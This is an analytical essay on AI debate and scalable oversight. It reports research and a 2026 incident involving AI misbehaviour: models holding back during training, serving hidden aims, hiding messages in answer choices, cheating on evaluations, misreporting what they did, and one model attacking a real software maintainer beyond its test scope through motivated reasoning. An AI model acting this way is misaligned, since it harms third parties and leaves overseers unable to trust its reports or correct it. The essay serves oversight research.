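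In 1954, researchers proved this way that a tour of 49 US cities was the shortest, and a person could check their proof by hand. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) gives a proof for a much larger problem that had taken over 136 years of processor time to solve. The proof is a 32-megabyte file, and one computer took about 24 days to check it. The judge would have to trust the checking program, which has 6,646 lines of code.

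### Weaker claims

If Alice can't prove that her plan is the best, she can make a weaker claim:

| Claim | What Alice has to show | What the judge may miss |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the best plan" | No plan can score higher | Nothing, if the limits are right |
| "It is within 10% of the best" | No plan can score much higher | An improvement worth up to 10% of the best score |
| "It is good enough" | The plan meets a standard set in advance | Any better plan, however much better |
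| "It is better than these alternatives" | The plan beats each one | Any better plan that is not on the list |

Suppose Alice proposes one batch of bread and three of cake, which earns 9. With the multipliers 2 and 1, she can show that no plan earns more than 10, so hers is within 10% of the best. With 3 and 0, she could show only that it is within 25%.

For the 85,900 cities, the multipliers gave a lower bound of 142,381,679 on the length of any tour, before any splitting into cases. The best known tour was 142,382,641 long, less than 0.001% more. Few judges would need to know whether a slightly shorter tour existed. But not every problem allows such a close bound. For arbitrary tables of distances, no known kind of short proof always works, even for showing that a tour is within 10% of the shortest.

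It is easier to show that a plan is good enough than to show that it is the best. Alice can show that a route takes less than 180 days just by letting the judge add up the times. But the judge won't learn from this whether a 100-day route exists.

If Alice's plan is compared with a list of named alternatives, it matters who writes the list, because Alice could fill it with bad plans. If Bob writes it, the judge learns that Alice's plan beats everything Bob could find, as in the vacation debate. For a vacation or a research programme, there is usually no formula for the quality of a plan, so nobody can prove a limit on how good a plan could be. Alice can then certify only the last two claims in the table, and only if the judge can assess the plans.

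### When both debaters hold back

Bob may know a better plan and not mention it. Normally he would win by naming it, and training would reinforce that behaviour. But training can reinforce only what Bob tries. Over 100,000 debates, he would be rewarded about 100 times if he named the plan in one debate in 1,000, but probably never if he named it in one in a billion.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) use the title term for when a model strategically chooses what to try during training so as to influence the result. They found that models they had taught to hold back on certain tasks could keep doing so through training designed to bring out their full ability.

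In a debate, Alice and Bob might both know of a research plan that would expose a fault they share, and both might prefer that people never try it. If neither mentions the plan, the judge can't distinguish this from a case where no better plan exists. Making one debater's gain the other's loss doesn't prevent this, because it only changes their rewards, and they might care more about hiding the plan.

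*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore calls for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards. Nobody yet knows how to get them. One idea in the paper is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's rewards don't fall much, she was probably not holding back. This test is weak if Bob has the same reason to hold back. Another idea is to collect many attempts from a model the developers trust. If the best attempt beats the debaters' plan, the debaters may be holding back. This test would miss a better plan that the debaters are hiding if the trusted model would never find it.

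UK AISI suggests changing the rules so that debaters can extend an answer that is correct but not the best possible. One open problem it lists is to find a protocol that prevents exploration hacking and prove that it works.

A proof that a plan is the best avoids the difficulty, because it holds whatever the debaters know. The bakery's multipliers, for example, prove that no plan can earn 11. A proof that a plan is within 10% of the best also helps, because it limits how much better a plan the debaters could be hiding.

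### Equally good plans

A plan may be as good as any other on everything the judge measures and still serve a hidden purpose. Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025) call this the *exploitable search problem* in *Unexploitable search*. Suppose many programs do a job equally well, and Alice picks one that will make a later attack easier. Her claim that no program scores higher is true, so Bob can't refute it.

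Alice could also use her choices to send messages, perhaps to a later copy of herself. Choosing one of 1,024 equally good plans conveys ten bits of information. A hundred such choices convey 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of ordinary text.

The post's example is an AI system that gives sound advice about which experiments to run but never mentions what its users have overlooked. One commenter objected that other advice would be better. If the judge could recognise the omission, advice that mentioned what was missing would win a direct comparison, so the worry would be that Bob might withhold it. The commenter thought the harder case was a harm too subtle for people to recognise even after the best possible explanation. In reply, one of the post's authors added harms that build up over many steps, when no single debate covers enough of the steps to reveal them.

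If Alice chose at random among equally good plans, she could serve a hidden purpose only by luck, but it is hard to make her choose at random. If training rewards variety, she can vary something irrelevant, such as the variable names in a program, and keep the part that serves her purpose. Developers could instead limit her choice by accepting only plans whose hash, written in binary, begins with a certain number of zeros. With 20 zeros, Alice would have to try about a million plans to find an acceptable one. But she may have so much freedom that removing it would take thousands of zeros, and then no search would ever succeed.

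### A game that rewards unpredictable choices

Hilton, Pfau and Irving propose a game instead:

1. Bob secretly chooses a rule that labels some plans "evil".
2. Alice proposes a plan without seeing the rule.
3. If the rule does not label her plan evil, Alice wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can offer a plan that scores about as well and that his rule does not label evil. Otherwise, Alice wins.

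Suppose four plans are equally good. If Alice always picks the first, Bob can win every time by choosing a rule that labels only that plan evil and offering the second. If she picks each plan a quarter of the time, Bob wins only a quarter of the games with a rule that labels just one plan evil. A hidden purpose that only the first plan serves would then succeed in a quarter of the games.

If computing power is unlimited and each rule labels a single plan evil, Alice does best by picking at random, with equal probability, among the top-scoring plans. Hilton, Pfau and Irving assume that near every harmful plan there is a harmless one that scores about as well, such as the same program without its security hole. At least half of Alice's choices should then be harmless, which is the modest first goal of their post.

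The same commenter argued that the game could lead a harmless Alice to propose harmful plans. Suppose Bob's rules can only separate harmful plans from harmless ones. If Alice always proposes harmless plans, Bob can choose a reversed rule that labels harmless plans evil, then win by offering a harmful plan with the same score. Alice's best strategy is therefore to propose harmful plans half the time, even if she would otherwise never propose one. The commenter saw no way to reduce that share to nearly zero.

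The author replied that Bob could choose from many other rules, most of them unrelated to safety, such as one based on whether a proposal draws on a particular paper. If only one in 1,000 top-scoring plans is harmful, an Alice who is equally likely to choose any of them will propose a harmful one 0.1% of the time. If she keeps favouring plans that serve one hidden purpose, Bob can pick a rule that labels those plans evil.

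This would at least make it hard for Alice to pursue one purpose across many answers. If a scheme needs ten answers to fit together, and each independently has an even chance of fitting, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. But the author agreed that keeping every kind of harm rare would require a very strong assumption about the available rules, and doubted that the assumption would hold for backdoors in code. The objection therefore still matters wherever a single harmful answer is enough.

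The commenter preferred to penalise Alice for departing from what a capable and careful person would do. The author replied that this requires people who can do the work, and that developers may not have them once AI systems are better at it than people.

Alice may also be bad at choosing unpredictably. If Bob has only the two rules in the commenter's example, the game works like matching pennies, where one player wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tested six models on a version of matching pennies. An opponent that had learned a model's habits earned 16–56% more than it would have if both sides had played perfectly. When the models could use a randomiser, the opponent's advantage was at most 14%.

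If Alice needs a randomiser anyway, the judge could ask both debaters to list equally good plans and then pick one at random. This would stop Alice from choosing the plan herself, much as a public procedure for generating a constant stops a designer from choosing a suspicious one. But if Bob shared Alice's hidden purpose, both could list only plans that served it.

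## Claims about a debater's own intentions and internal states

The judge could ask both debaters whether they serve the same hidden purpose, but if Alice replies "I have no other aim" or "I did my best on this task", Bob can rarely refute her with words alone.

### Why Bob has so little to show

The evidence about Alice's aims lies inside her, and the judge can't check what Bob reports from her activations. Everyone can see how Alice behaves, but the same behaviour usually fits several motives. If she writes a program with a security hole, she may have planted it, overlooked it or misread the instructions. AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda, warns that sabotage of research is likely to be hard to tell from incompetence. A companion agenda, *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, suggests running many variations of an ambiguous case. A single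 hole is weak evidence of intent, but if Alice leaves holes only in code that nobody will review, carelessness becomes a poor explanation.

If Alice has a hidden aim and Bob is a copy of her, he probably shares it. He may stay silent about it because developers who learned of it might train it out of both of them.

The claim "I did my best" is easier to refute, because it implies something about what Alice can do. Suppose she solves 60 problems out of 100, and a copy of her solves 90 after being told that low scores will lead to more training. Bob can show the judge the extra solutions. These prove that she could have done better, but not that she held back on purpose, since small changes in wording can also affect a model's score. If every copy holds back in the same way, Bob has no better attempt to show.

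Putting the burden of proof on Alice doesn't help much either. She can prove that a program meets its specification, but even an honest Alice has no proof that she lacks other aims. A judge who required such proof would reject the claim from honest and dishonest debaters alike.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Developers might hope to train models to answer such questions truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains why this is hard. *Latent knowledge* is what a model has worked out internally but does not necessarily report.

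In the center's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. The system learns to predict what the camera will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the system may represent the theft internally while correctly predicting footage of a diamond. Developers therefore train a "reporter", which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

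At least two kinds of reporter could do well in this training. One translates the system's internal information into answers, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever the person is right.

Suppose people label 10,000 training cases and the footage fools them in 100. The truthful reporter matches their labels 9,900 times, and the reporter that imitates them matches all 10,000, so training favours the imitator. Even if the developers could remove the 100 bad labels, the two would only tie. The center considered many ways to make training favour the truthful reporter, such as penalising complicated reporters, but for each one it could describe a model that would defeat it.

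Training by debate has a similar weakness because it rewards Alice for convincing the judge. In the diamond example, Bob might keep the judge from being misled by suggesting that someone open the vault. Nobody can check Alice's aims in a comparable way, so there is no reliable set of correct answers to train on.

### Models with a known hidden aim

Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose aims they know. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the systems that grade answers in training. They first taught it that reward models have 52 flaws, all invented for the study, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The model learned to exploit the flaws, and further training taught it not to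 reveal its objective when asked.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Bob is in much the same position if he can only question Alice.

The successful teams had help from documents in the training data that described the flaws and could be found by searching. A real hidden aim that emerged by accident might leave no such documents.

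Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These are detection rates, like those for bugs. If the judge starts with a 30% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, an audit that finds nothing lowers it to 27% at the 13% detection rate and to 20% at the 42% rate.

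### Asking the model

An honest Alice may not know her own aims. In *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025), Lindsey at Anthropic tested whether models can report their internal states. He recorded the activation pattern associated with a concept, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes and named the concept, because the injection might just make the model more likely to agree.

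Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, noticed a single concept in its own internal state about 20% of the time at the most favourable setting. So a model's reports about itself sometimes depend on what is happening inside it, but not reliably. Noticing a concept is also much simpler than recognising an aim, and the model had no reason to conceal what it noticed.

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI tried to remove a model's reason to hide its misbehaviour. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer. In tests that OpenAI designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average.

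The 4.4% is a share of all cases, not of all misdeeds. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it failed to confess to more than a fifth of its misdeeds. The method also has the problem of the diamond, because another model grades the confessions and can reward only the honesty it recognises.

Models without such training can give unreliable accounts even of their own recent actions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes security tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters within set rules. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by attacking the system that ran the test. When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some said the actions were permitted, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding.

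In a debate, Bob could refute "I stayed within the rules" by showing the judge the rule and a log of the action that broke it, but he couldn't refute "I thought it was allowed" in the same way.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Some claims about motives can be tested. Suppose Alice says that she keeps her promises because her developers want her to. She may instead keep them because the *grader*, the automated process that scores her in training, rewards it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, she will behave the same way under either motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separates the two motives by making a model believe that the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

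Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the model follows its developers, the second copy should break the promise more often, and if it follows its grader, the first copy should.

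The team tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved early and late in a training run that aimed only at capability, with no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. A judge could understand this refutation of Alice's claim without examining her internals, and someone could repeat the experiment to check it.

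Højmark and colleagues chose not to simply state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

They also had to give the developers or users an opposing preference. In early trials with documents about only one party, models guessed that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a model trying to please its users might follow the grader's preferences.

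To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the test correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. The test also showed that an open model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

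Bob can't run this experiment during a debate because it requires retraining Alice, so the developers would have to do it. It also tests only motives that someone has thought of, and only on the kinds of task in the experiment. It doesn't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other aim. Alice's claim to have no other aim could therefore still be false even if the test found no sign of reward-seeking.

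### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

An incident in July 2026 showed how far a model's answers can differ from its conduct. UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise.

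*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on replays of the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The team edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue or asked it about the attack.

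With about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also frequently carried out attacks that they would have called harmful if asked. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions when the team asked whether the maintainer was real.

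Mythos 5 may not have been lying when it called the attack harmful. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a judge who asks Alice what she would do could get a sincere answer and still learn little about how she will act.

Mythos 5's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated are better evidence of a motive. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. All of them supported the conclusion that would let Mythos 5 continue with its plan, whereas ordinary mistakes would presumably sometimes support the opposite conclusion. The team calls this motivated reasoning and thinks the motive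 was probably to complete the task, but they had no access to the details of the model's training and regard their evidence as indirect.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
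| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked. But if the models' written reasoning reflects their actual reasons, GPT-5.5 refrained mainly because it expected the attack to fail, and it might behave worse where attacking is easier.

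### When a model suspects a test

Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but their reasoning was also much more likely to include suspicion that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5's reasoning did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better aims and how much from better recognition of tests.

The problem has since grown. In December, UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test.

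Suppose a model behaves well in 100 tests but suspects it is being tested in 96 of them. Only the other four show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. A model that misbehaved half the time when unsuspecting would still behave well in all four about 6% of the time. The 96 runs are weaker evidence, but they still count because a model can suspect a test without acting differently.

Anthropic's investigators examined models' internal states and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, they found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 32% for the older Opus 5. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

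A model that suspects it is in an alignment test may behave better than usual, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may see no harm in an attack. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated challenges that its tool results were fabricated.

If Bob shows the judge a test in which Alice attacked someone, she can reply that she knew the person wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to still treat such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a person who was real. A judge who follows this advice will give more weight to bad behaviour in a test than to good behaviour, at least for models that often suspect they are being tested.

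### Honest statements that serve another aim

Alice may also pursue a hidden aim without saying anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. She wins the debate honestly, but the judge also comes to believe this claim about the cause, which was not in question and which nobody examined.

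Like choices among equally good plans, choices among correct answers can carry a message. In an example adapted from the paper, Alice has to find an item with a certain property in a long list, and the suitable items are split evenly between the two halves of the list. She searches the second half 60% of the time to signal "yes" on some unrelated matter, and 40% of the time to signal "no". Every item she returns is a correct answer. After 100 answers, someone who knows the code can read the signal with about 97% reliability by seeing which half supplied more of them.

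Holland and colleagues prove a related result for the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice states probabilities. Because the judge has to tolerate small errors, Alice can signal a secret by shifting all her figures slightly up or down. The shifted figures are not strictly honest, but each is accurate enough to pass. In the paper's least sensitive case, shifts of up to 1 in 2,400 barely change her chance of winning. The information revealed grows with the number of steps and the square of the shift, so revealing most of the secret with shifts of that size would take on the order of six million steps.

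Their partial remedy lets Bob object if Alice's recent figures are biased in one direction. Averaging over 10,000 steps can reveal a bias about 100 times smaller than checking a single step could, though the judge has to do more work to confirm it. Shifts that alternate up and down would cancel out in the average and go undetected.

The remedy also can't expose Alice's bias in the bridge debate, where her figures may all be exact and the bias lies in her choice of evidence. Bob could point to evidence she left out, such as flood damage, but this wouldn't show that the bridge is safe. If the rules reward him only for defeating her answer, he has no reason to mention it.

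## What courts do about withheld evidence

Courts have long dealt with people who, like Alice, hold the only evidence that could refute them. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), the Court of King's Bench in England heard the case of a chimney sweep's boy who found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The goldsmith's apprentice took out the stones while pretending to weigh it. The boy refused an offer of three halfpence and asked for the jewel back, but the apprentice returned only the empty socket.

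The boy could not show what the stones were worth, because the goldsmith had them. Several people in the trade therefore testified about the price of the finest jewel that would fit the socket. The Chief Justice told the jury to "presume the strongest against" the goldsmith unless he produced the jewel and showed that it was worth less, and the jury made that presumption.

This is an *adverse inference*, the conclusion that evidence would have hurt the party that withheld or destroyed it. It was reasonable here because everyone knew the goldsmith had taken the stones, and the socket limited how valuable they could have been. If nobody had known whether the socket ever held a stone, his failure to produce one would have been very weak evidence against him.

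The Legal Action Group, in *Desert island judgments*, finds essentially the same reasoning behind the modern duty of public authorities to litigate with their cards "face up" when someone challenges their decisions in court.

### Making the parties hand evidence over

Having the evidence is better than guessing what it contains. In US federal courts, the parties to a civil case can get information from each other before trial through a process called *discovery*. The University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* sets out the rules.

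Under Rule 26, each side must identify, without waiting for a request, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. It doesn't have to volunteer anything that would only hurt its case. A 1991 draft in the Federal Judicial Center's *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* was broader and covered information that "bears significantly on any claim or defense". Under the present rule, the other side has to ask for harmful material. It can ask for anything relevant that isn't privileged (legally protected, like most messages between lawyer and client), if the request is proportionate to the case. In deciding whether it is, the judge considers, among other things, how unequal the parties' access to the information is.

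Several other provisions make it harder to hide things:

- A party that learns that an earlier answer was wrong or incomplete in an important way must correct it.
- An evasive answer counts as a failure to answer.
- A party that withholds a document as privileged must describe it well enough for the others to assess the claim.
- A party can't put off its initial disclosures because it has not finished investigating.

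If a party breaks these rules, Rule 37 allows the judge to exclude evidence it failed to disclose, tell the jury about the failure, treat a disputed fact as settled in the other side's favour, or even decide the case against it.

Prosecutors have a stronger duty, which the US Supreme Court set out in *Brady v. Maryland* (Douglas, 1963). Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said that his companion, Boblit, had done the killing. Brady's lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements. The prosecution showed him several but withheld one in which Boblit admitted the killing, and Brady learned of it only after he was sentenced to death.

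In Brady v. Maryland, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's right to due process if they withhold favourable evidence that he has requested and that matters to his guilt or punishment. This applies even if they acted in good faith, because the aim is to avoid an unfair trial rather than to punish prosecutors. Brady got a new hearing on his punishment but not on his guilt, since the state court had ruled that nothing in the withheld confession could have reduced his crime below first-degree murder.

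In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Court limited prosecutors' duty of disclosure to evidence with a reasonable probability of changing the result. Prosecutors therefore have to judge how much a document would help the defence while trying to win the case themselves. A debater with a similar duty would have the same conflict of interest.

### Lost records

A judge can't order a party to hand over something that no longer exists. Under Rule 37(e), if a party loses an electronic record it should have kept for a lawsuit because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the record can't be replaced, the judge may repair any harm the loss did to the other side. The judge may presume that the record was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party intended to deprive the other side of it.

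Some courts used to be stricter. Allman (2020) cites a 2002 decision that allowed juries to draw an adverse inference from evidence lost through mere negligence. Since December 2015, a single national standard has reserved such severe measures for intentional losses (Allman, 2024), a change some lawyers called the "end of sanctions".

Intent matters because evidence that someone deliberately destroyed is more likely to have hurt their case than evidence lost by accident. Suppose Alice keeps logs of her work in 1,000 debates, and 300 of the logs contain something that would hurt her case. If a faulty disk destroys 5% of the logs, it destroys 15 harmful ones and 35 harmless ones. A missing log then has a 30% chance of being harmful, the same as any other log. If Alice also deletes half of the harmful logs that survive, about 157 harmful logs and 35 harmless ones are missing, and the chance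 that a missing log was harmful rises to 82%.

### When silence counts in an English court

English judges have more discretion. In *Wisniewski v Central Manchester Health Authority* (1998), Lord Justice Brooke listed four principles for cases where a witness is absent or silent:

1. The court may draw an adverse inference if the witness might be expected to have important evidence.
2. The inference may strengthen the other side's evidence or weaken the evidence of the side that should have called the witness.
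3. The other side must first have offered some evidence of its own on the point, "however weak".
4. A good reason for the absence rules the inference out, and a credible but less than satisfactory one may weaken it or rule it out.

In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), the UK Supreme Court treated drawing inferences from a witness's absence as a matter of common sense rather than strict law. A Royal Mail employee said the company had repeatedly turned him down for jobs because of his race. The company called as witnesses two managers who knew how recruitment worked, but none of the people who had rejected him. He argued that the tribunal should have inferred from their absence that the successful applicants were of a different race and that the recruiters knew his race.

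The Court disagreed. It saw no reason to think the company was hiding anything by not calling the recruiters, who had sifted through thousands of applications. Nobody could reasonably expect the company to call witnesses just in case they remembered something that helped the other side. The Court also said anyone who asks for an adverse inference must first say exactly what the judge should infer.

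Two cases about missing measurements had opposite results. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving things 260* (2025) quotes at length from the second judgment, which also discusses the first. In the first case, *Keefe* (2010), a shipping company denied that its boats were too noisy, but it had broken a legal duty to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal said that judges in such cases should view the claimant's evidence "benevolently" and the defendant's critically, because the defendant has made the claim hard to prove.

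In *Johnstone* (2025), a man whose wife had died of an asbestos-related cancer sued the garage where she had worked in an office. He argued that the garage's missing air-monitoring records should count against it. The same court refused to draw that inference. The duty to monitor had covered only about the last fifth of her employment. Nothing showed that the garage had to keep the records for more than five years, so it could have thrown them away long before the trial. The records would also have covered the air in the workshop, not in her office.

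### Why silence can reveal everything

Economists have worked out when a judge should assume the worst about withheld evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who can't lie but may withhold information. Suppose the seller offers closed boxes that can hold up to 100 apples and says that each contains "at least six". Buyers can conclude that each contains exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume that the boxes are empty. Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year.

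The same argument applies in a debate. Suppose Alice holds a test report that scores her program 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely. She wants the judge to rate the program as highly as possible. She can show the report or say nothing, but she can't forge it.

1. Suppose the judge rates a silent Alice at the average, 50. If her report says 100, she does better by showing it.
2. Silence now means that the score is 0 or 50, so the judge should rate it at 25. If her report says 50, she does better by showing it too.
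3. Only an Alice with a score of 0 has any reason to stay silent, so the judge should rate silence at 0.

The judge learns the score in every case, without discovery or an opponent, but has to reason through all three steps. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, showed that competition can reduce the need for this reasoning. If Alice and Bob both have the report and want opposite verdicts, Bob will show a score of 0, so even a naive judge will see it. This doesn't help if only Alice has the report.

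### When there may be nothing to reveal

Grossman assumed buyers know the seller has counted the apples. In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye studied what happens when outsiders aren't sure whether the other party has any information.

Suppose only half the debaters have a test report, and the others can't prove they have none. Out of 600 debaters, 300 have no report, and the other 300 are split evenly among scores of 0, 50 and 100. Those with 50 or 100 show their reports. The silent debaters are the 300 without a report, whose programs are worth 50 on average, and the 100 with a score of 0. The judge should therefore rate a silent debater's program at 37.5, the average for this group, so a debater with a score of 0 gains 37.5 points by hiding it.

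| Share of debaters with a report | Correct rating for silence | Share of silent debaters with nothing to hide |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 90% | 12.5 | 25% |
| 50% | 37.5 | 75% |
| 10% | 48.2 | 96% |

The ratings are right on average but unfair to honest debaters who have no report. If 90% of debaters have a report, an honest Alice without one gets a rating of 12.5, although programs like hers are worth 50 on average. If only 10% have one, her rating is nearly fair, but so many of the debaters who show no report are honest that a liar can hide among them.

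The English decisions fit this pattern. In *Keefe* the company had a duty to have the measurements, so their absence was suspicious. In *Johnstone* the records might well have been gone even if the garage had complied with the law.

The judge may also not know how much evidence there is. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* models advisers who can't lie but can choose which facts to mention, such as a lobbyist who hides an unfavourable analysis. If Alice runs 20 tests on the program and it fails ten, she can show the judge only the ten it passed, and all her evidence will be genuine. A judge who knows she ran 20 can ask for the rest, but one who doesn't may think the program passed every test.

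People don't always reason as the theory assumes, even when they know the other side has the information. In laboratory experiments by the economists Jin, Luca and Martin, one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A second player then guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. The first players tended to reveal high numbers and hide low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

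Such a judge makes hiding evidence worthwhile. In the first version of the test-report example, where everyone has a report, if the judge rates silence at 30 instead of 0, Alice gains 30 points by hiding the worst report. Judges in AI debates might improve by practicing on cases where the developers know what Alice withheld and tell the judge afterwards.

### Court rules for AI debaters

Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy for debate because experts in court also have to explain things to people who lack their knowledge. They think studying when legal arguments reach the truth would help in designing debates. They also suggest that the judge punish misleading behaviour that the other debater exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

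Some other ideas for AI debate resemble court rules. Letting each debater see the other's activations is a form of discovery. When a debater could reveal another pixel but doesn't, treating that as an admission is an inference from silence. OpenAI's confession training rewards models for admitting faults, but not as part of a debate.

Debate researchers don't seem to have proposed or tested a full set of disclosure rules. One modelled on the courts might look like this:

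- **Discovery.** The developers' system, not Alice, records her tests, tool use and working notes, and Bob can read all of it.
- **Disclosure.** Before Bob replies, Alice must list any evidence against her claim that she knows of.
- **Missing records.** Alice loses if she deleted a record or worked around the logging system. If a record disappeared by accident, the developers rerun the work and the debate.

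These duties might suit AI debaters better than lawyers. A lawyer has to argue for the client even when the evidence is unfavorable, but Alice can choose her answer. If she finds damaging evidence before the debate, she can give a different answer instead of hiding the evidence.

The rules would help with some kinds of false claim much more than others:

| Rule | Planted secret | Hidden motive | Bug nobody knows of |
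|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Strong, if the log shows her planting it | Weak, since she may never write the motive down | Helps Bob search but contains no record of the bug |
| Disclosure | Works if someone might catch her concealing it | Weak, since she may not know her own motives | Gives her nothing to disclose |
| Missing records | Deters her from deleting the evidence | Helps only if a record of the motive existed | Reveals nothing about the bug |

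### A planted secret

If the system was recording when Alice multiplied two primes to get 11413, Bob can find the primes in the log. If she made the number before the recording began and refuses to reveal the primes, the judge can still hold that refusal against her, as the jury did with the goldsmith, but only with independent evidence that she made the number.

If the designers of Dual_EC_DRBG had been required to document how they chose the point *Q*, a missing record would have counted against them, as the missing noise measurements counted against the shipping company. It would have been a reason to suspect that they knew the secret multiplier, but not proof that they used it to read anyone's messages.

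### A hidden motive

A motive may leave no record. The best place to look for evidence of one may be Alice's working notes. US courts protect lawyers' equivalent notes. Even when a judge orders a party to hand over documents prepared for a trial, the judge must protect the lawyers' "mental impressions" and opinions. Developers don't have to give an AI system this protection, but if Alice loses points for what her notes reveal, training may teach her to write harmless-looking ones.

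Asking Alice to disclose her motives also does little good, and a judge who treated a denial as an admission would rule against every honest debater.

Brooke's third principle suggests that a fairer rule would require Bob to produce some evidence first. If the logs show that Alice left security holes only in code that nobody would review, the judge can ask her to explain the pattern. An evasive answer would count against her.

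### A bug nobody knows of

Alice can't disclose a bug she doesn't know about, however honest she is. If she knows of 20% of the bugs and discloses all of those, her silence is as informative as Bob searching with a 20% detection rate and finding nothing. It would lower a 30% chance of a bug to only about 26%.

If a judge treated silence about weaknesses as concealment, a debater with none to disclose would lose every time. In training, this would also teach her to invent minor weaknesses to disclose. Her opponent and the judge would then have to search a long list of trivial weaknesses for any serious ones.

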